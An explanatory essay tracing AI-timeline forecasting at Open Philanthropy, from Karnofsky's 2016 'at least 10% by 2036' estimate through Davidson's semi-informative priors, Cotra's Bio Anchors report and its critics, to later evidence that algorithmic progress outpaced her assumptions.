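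The review could have counted against the estimate. Karnofsky wrote that he would be thinking "quite differently" if surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades away from the brain's processing power. Muehlhauser had found that neither was the case. Karnofsky called these considerations secondary to the advisers' list and their estimates.

### From "very little" to "at least 10%"

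Karnofsky agreed that very little was known. He wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the chance of transformative AI in the coming decades, and that trying might be futile. His own estimate is compatible with this view, since someone who has no idea when something will happen can still assign a modest probability to it happening in the next 20 years.

Muehlhauser's 10 to 120 year interval supports Karnofsky's estimate, though Karnofsky did not cite it. If Muehlhauser's 70% is spread evenly over the 110 years, about 7 percentage points fall between October 2025 and May 2036. He might have put another 5 or 15 points on earlier dates, which would give HLMI a 12% or 22% chance by May 2036.

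The result depends on how far into the future the uncertainty extends. Karnofsky noted that TOP100 implied a 90% chance of HLMI well within 200 years. Spreading that 90% evenly over 200 years puts 9% in the first 20 years, compared with about 2% if it is spread over 1,000 years. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had said that AI might not turn evil for hundreds or even thousands of years. Karnofsky thought this plausible for some forms of AI but had found no systematic argument for it, and he trusted surveys more than brief public statements. The surveys may have mattered more to his estimate than he suggested, because they helped him justify a timescale of 200 years rather than 1,000.

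Karnofsky also had to answer the objection that prioritising AI risk was a form of Pascal's Mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward, and the victim pays because even a tiny chance of the reward seems worth the price. He had previously made this objection to arguments for funding work on AI risk, and he still rejected the idea that a probability must be fairly high because nobody can prove it is low.

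He replied that his investigation could have led to a lower number. A longer and more varied list of open problems, or more pessimistic advisers, would have lowered his estimate. He also gave some other exciting technologies less than 10%. He saw at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same chance of an extremely effective drug against many kinds of cancer.

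This answers the charge, since 10% is not a tiny probability, but it does less to justify the 10% estimate itself. The people best placed to talk Karnofsky out of his estimate were friends from the same movement, so their agreement is less reassuring than outsiders' would have been. He also argued that he could find no solid justification for going below 10%. That comes close to the reasoning he had rejected, because with such weak evidence it would be just as hard to justify going below 5% or 20%.

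Karnofsky did not expect to convince strangers. He wrote that the surveys and trends alone would not justify his view, and that readers could check the rest of his reasoning only by becoming experts or finding advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his own.

### The 10% estimate after 2016

Ajeya Cotra joined Open Philanthropy as a researcher in July 2016. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she called the estimate a "kind of important plank" in the case for making AI risk a focus area and giving it particular attention from senior staff. In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was planning to increase its giving and had to decide which causes would receive the money. Its staff wanted to rely less on Karnofsky's earlier conversations, so Cotra began the work that became Bio Anchors.

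In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), her colleague Tom Davidson set aside how AI works and asked what to expect if one knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they were putting in, and that they had not succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

In the simplest version, each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt. After N failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + m), where a larger m means the task looked harder at the start. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets m at 2, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious goals in science and with past technologies that transformed society,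 and chose an m of about 300. This lowered the chance by 2036 to 4%. When he accounted for rapid growth in the number of researchers and the computation they used, his central estimate rose to 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his estimate with Karnofsky's. The two are close, especially as AGI, as Davidson defines it, is harder to achieve than transformative AI. He also found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to rule out probabilities above 15% for 2036, but does not by itself justify one below 5%. This is a better argument than Karnofsky had in 2016 for giving a figure near 10% when little is known. But Davidson admitted that his choice of m was highly subjective and that his method overestimated near-term probabilities because it ignored how far existing systems were from AGI. When he assumed that nobody would build AGI before the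 end of 2028, his figure for 2036 roughly halved.

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) combined these reports in a summary table. He now gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The review is not in the table. The 2016 AI Impacts survey, which he read as implying about 20% by 2036, replaces TOP100, and Bio Anchors replaces the older hardware estimates. The companion study has a row under "Angles on the burden of proof", where Karnofsky uses it to answer the same objection about past hype. He noted that the companion study had not received the outside expert review that most of the other reports had.

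### The dispute over funding

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (20 December 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accused Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism of having had "bad AI timelines". He believed that these timelines had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of views he considered saner. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the outlook in Cotra's 2020 report, whose median AI timeline was about 30 years. He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong.

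Yudkowsky did not accept the estimate of a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 as a defence, and thought that conceding it had done harm. He compared the concession to an announcement on a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in an expensive suit announces that, according to his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

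Karnofsky replied on the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". While overseeing the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He now thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031, and conceded that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he thought doing what people with shorter timelines wanted would often have been worse, partly because many of them favoured less work on policy.

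Another reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence against the charge. The commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI than Yudkowsky described, because many staff thought they could make more difference in those scenarios. A funder can believe that AI is probably 30 years away and still spend mainly on the possibility that it will arrive in ten.

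A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median timeline of about 30 years fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's view around 2020. But the researcher thought this view had made little difference to grants for technical research. An Open Philanthropy staff member had once refused to share an opinion with the group, fearing that grantees would adapt their views to it.

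Yudkowsky nevertheless suspected that people funded by Open Philanthropy had learned what it wanted to hear. As an example, he said superforecasters had put only a 1% chance on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter replied that the published forecast implied at least 5%. The same forecasters had predicted in 2022 that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run in 2025. If they had been trying to match Open Philanthropy's views, they would have predicted faster progress. Yudkowsky partly accepted this and said he should update somewhat towards thinking the forecasters had been honest and wrong.

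The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, cited a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute in which eight participants gave median dates for AGI between 2024 and 2079, with a median of 2034. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's description of effective altruists in Oxford, but it does not show how Open Philanthropy spent its money. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser said of Open Philanthropy that "no single institutional view exists", though he was discussing how dangerous superintelligence would be, not when it would arrive.

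Karnofsky's 2016 post is stronger evidence than these recollections because he wrote it at the time. It shows that, four years before Cotra's report, the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason for giving AI risk such high priority. It doesn't show how much money went to preparing for early AI, and the main replies did not break down the grants. Yudkowsky's claim of harm also depends on what would have happened without Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's defenders could argue that even fewer people would have taken the danger seriously without it, but Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought only ChatGPT had broken the deadlock.

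## From brain-computing estimates to the Bio Anchors report

The 30-year median in that dispute came from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra reworked hardware extrapolation, the method that Muehlhauser had decided in April 2016 to give very little weight.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Hardware extrapolation compares an estimate of the brain's operations per second with the trend in computer prices. Muehlhauser took his examples from AI Impacts, including one that drew on a workshop about brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain in a computer).

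| Estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec's method | Brain-equivalent computing for $3 an hour | Already reached in 2015 |
| Moravec's own prediction in 2009 | Brain-equivalent computer for $1,000 | 2029 to 2039 |
| Brain-emulation workshop | AI competes with a person earning $100 an hour | 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on assumptions |

AI Impacts listed two other estimates, one of about 2019 and one of 2042 to 2087.

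Some of the spread comes from the price forecasters chose. A $1,000 computer that runs constantly for three years costs about four cents an hour, so Moravec's 2009 prediction set a much stricter standard than $3 an hour. Forecasters also disagreed about the brain and changed their minds. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

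Muehlhauser had four objections to the method:

- Estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
- The brain does not work much like today's computers.
- Good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and a lot of hardware can make up for crude algorithms.
- Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck.

He illustrated the last objection with honeybees. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survives outside the lab, finds its own energy and builds a home with others. Some forecasters added extra years for the difficulty of software, but the adjustments he had seen all seemed to be based on gut feeling.

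The $3 estimate has the same problem. If it was right, the hardware for a human-level machine already cost far less than most American workers in 2015, so something other than hardware was missing. Otherwise, nobody knew how much hardware such a machine would need.

Muehlhauser had already raised all four objections in his original text of October 2015, but he drew a milder conclusion from them then. He wrote that most people who tried the exercise expected human-level hardware to cost $1 million between "a few years ago" and about 2055, and he found it "interesting" that this agreed so closely with expert opinion. In April 2016 he called the agreement only "a bit interesting". In both versions he warned that the experts might have got their dates from Moravec and Kurzweil.

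In the April revision, Muehlhauser also added that perhaps the most important weakness of hardware extrapolations is that they measure computing power in operations per second, which leaves out advances such as better algorithms. He saw no clear way to extrapolate those advances. Yet in the review's conclusion he cited hardware trends as weak evidence for HLMI this century, which is hard to reconcile with giving them very little weight.

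### Training a model instead of running a brain

Cotra's main change was to estimate the computation needed to train an AI model, whereas Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to match a brain. A computer as fast as a brain also needs the right program. In machine learning, training produces that program, and it takes far more computation than running the trained model for a second.

Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she was forecasting the cost of training a single model that would transform the world if people deployed many copies of it. It did not have to be full AGI. She counted the cost in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Her formula multiplies three quantities:

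*training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points*

The middle quantity is the "horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a long project. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model.

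Cotra considered a model that learns new video games and is about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. She assumed that it would run at 10¹¹ FLOP per second and need 750 million data points, one for each byte in a mouse's genome, with an hour of experience per data point. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which she priced at $2.25 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that in 2020, but nobody had trained such a model, so she doubted that the size of the genome was a good guide to the amount of data needed.

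Ajeya Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She then used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train the model with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
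| Neural network, short horizon | Seconds or minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Hours or days per data point | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Months or years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

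The probabilities add up to 90%. Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that even the evolution figure was too low, and assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive this century. She thought someone could defend reserving 25%, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50%. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, used less computation in training than evolution used in one second. If AI were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a tiny jellyfish.

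She also assigned less probability to the lowest estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a transformative model needed only slightly more, some company would already have built one. This adjustment removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor's distribution, and she lowered the anchor's weight accordingly.

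To turn these estimates into dates, Cotra projected that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, chips would get cheaper, and companies would spend more on training. Her median date for when the computation would become affordable was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. When she released the work in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In August 2022 she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040.

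### How far Bio Anchors answers the objections

Bio Anchors still relies on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation, but this uncertainty affects the forecast less than the choice of anchor does. Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the brain's computation, and noted that a tenfold change in model size changes the computation needed for training about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more data. If the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year, a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by less than four years. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 14 orders of magnitude apart, or about 25 years at the same growth rate.

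Bio Anchors partly answers the objection that brains do not work like computers. Cotra took only a rough size from the brain, and estimated the number of parameters and the amount of data from existing neural networks. She still had to assume that a network of about that size could do what a brain does. As a check, she noted that her method implied the AI of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than a bee and much less capable than a mouse, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. Muehlhauser, by contrast, had used the bee to argue that matching an animal's computing power does not reproduce its abilities.

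Cotra responded to the point that algorithms can replace hardware by including algorithmic progress in the model, so the computation needed falls every year. This corrects the structure of the older forecasts if the rate of progress is about right.

The software objection is the hardest to judge. Training replaces much of the programming, but someone still has to design the model and find suitable tasks and data. Cotra assumed that researchers could do this with a few years of effort once they had the computation, and the success of large language models since 2020 supports that assumption. However, her weights for the anchors were personal judgements, and she wrote that she chose the lifetime anchor's factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily". Muehlhauser's complaint about gut feeling still applies to these numbers, although readers can now see each one and replace it.

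The documented link between the review and Bio Anchors is indirect. Karnofsky cited the review in 2016 when he gave his estimate of at least 10%, and Cotra's work began partly as an attempt to give such estimates a better basis. She wrote that the report emerged from discussions with Dario Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, and Paul Christiano, who worked on AI Impacts with Grace. She may have had Muehlhauser's objections in mind, but this is only an inference, since anyone who knew the older forecasts well could have seen the same weaknesses.

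### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander retold the argument as a dialogue in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky says people keep making such estimates and it has never worked. He predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biology-inspired estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

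Moravec's record fits this complaint. In 1988 he expected to wait 22 years, and in 1999 he expected to wait 41. Cotra's record does not fit it, because her median went from 32 years away in 2020 to 18 years away in 2022.

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. If the existing approach would not succeed until the 2050s, the many people looking for a better one would probably find it sooner. Either way, AI would arrive before the date in the report.

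Karnofsky replied in December 2021 that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would develop transformative AI. He had already called Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative in a summary on his blog, Cold Takes. In a post for sceptics generally, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out, but still found it useful for setting rough limits on AI timelines.

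A date is easier to defend as a probable upper limit than as a forecast. Suppose that training a transformative model by a known but expensive method will probably be affordable by 2052. Transformative AI will then probably arrive by 2052, and could arrive much earlier if someone finds a cheaper method, so the report would be compatible with Yudkowsky's new approach. But this defence works only if readers treat 2052 as a late date, and a funder who treats it as the most likely date will prepare too slowly.

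### Faster algorithms

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. He used "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it. Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, which came after Cotra's report, calculates it by multiplying software quality, the FLOP a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even if a company buys no new chips.

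The table shows growth per year. The 2.8 is Alexander's total for Cotra divided by his figure for algorithms; he did not give it in prose.

| | Cotra's assumption | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

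GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, about 12 orders of magnitude less than the middle of Cotra's anchors. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth. Growth of 3.6-fold a year gives 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years, reaching the middle anchors around 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold gives 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 12 years, reaching them around 2032. Replacing only the figure for algorithms raises the slower rate to about 8.3-fold and cuts the time to 13 years, so algorithms account for most of the difference.

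According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was close on both spending and chip prices. She left out the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Companies cannot keep lengthening runs at this rate for long, because runs of more than about nine months waste money. Epoch AI expected them to reach that limit around 2027.

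Cotra had warned readers about this weak point herself, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image-recognition programs. They found that by 2019 the best program needed about 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy, which meant that the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise a task that no machine can yet do.

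That adjustment explains less than a third of the error. Halving every 16 months equals a 1.7-fold gain each year, still far below 3.0. The larger problem was the choice of task. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent rate varied tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers had already found most of the improvements.

Muehlhauser therefore identified the right weakness when he warned about operations per second. Unlike the older forecasters, Cotra included algorithms in her calculation, but her figure for them turned out to be her most damaging mistake. Muehlhauser had noted that few people had measured progress in software, and named a 2013 study by Grace as an exception. Five years later, that study and the Hernandez and Brown paper were the only systematic measurements Cotra knew of. Muehlhauser was too pessimistic in one respect, though, because researchers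 have since found ways to estimate the trend.

John Crox took the newer growth rates from Epoch AI and used them in 2025 to update Davidson's model. Alexander writes that the updated model gave AGI in 2030, but the growth rates explain only part of that change. They moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from a more debatable estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox also put growth in Davidson's original model at 2.5-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, 12 orders of magnitude take 30 years, which is much closer to Cotra's median of 2052.

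Alexander's view that Cotra's date was about 20 years too late is based on current forecasts. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether it needs the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP, far less, or something other than more computation. The measurements show that Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, but they can't show that her anchors were right.

Even the 3.0-fold figure may be too low. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see training data that outsiders have to estimate. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, only about 1,000 times what GPT-3 needed. A commenter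 pointed out that the strongest models may have used more.

In the figures Alexander used, computation grew slightly faster than algorithms improved, so algorithms were not the main source of progress. The way outsiders measure progress may explain the disagreement. Epoch AI compares models' capabilities with the computation used to train them, and credits software with the gains that extra computation does not explain. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used for Claude had typically been too high. If so, outsiders have credited computation with some of the gains that came from better algorithms.

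A single yearly rate may not describe algorithmic progress well, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers who tested it on small models would see almost no progress, even though it would cut the computation needed to train a large model to a quarter.
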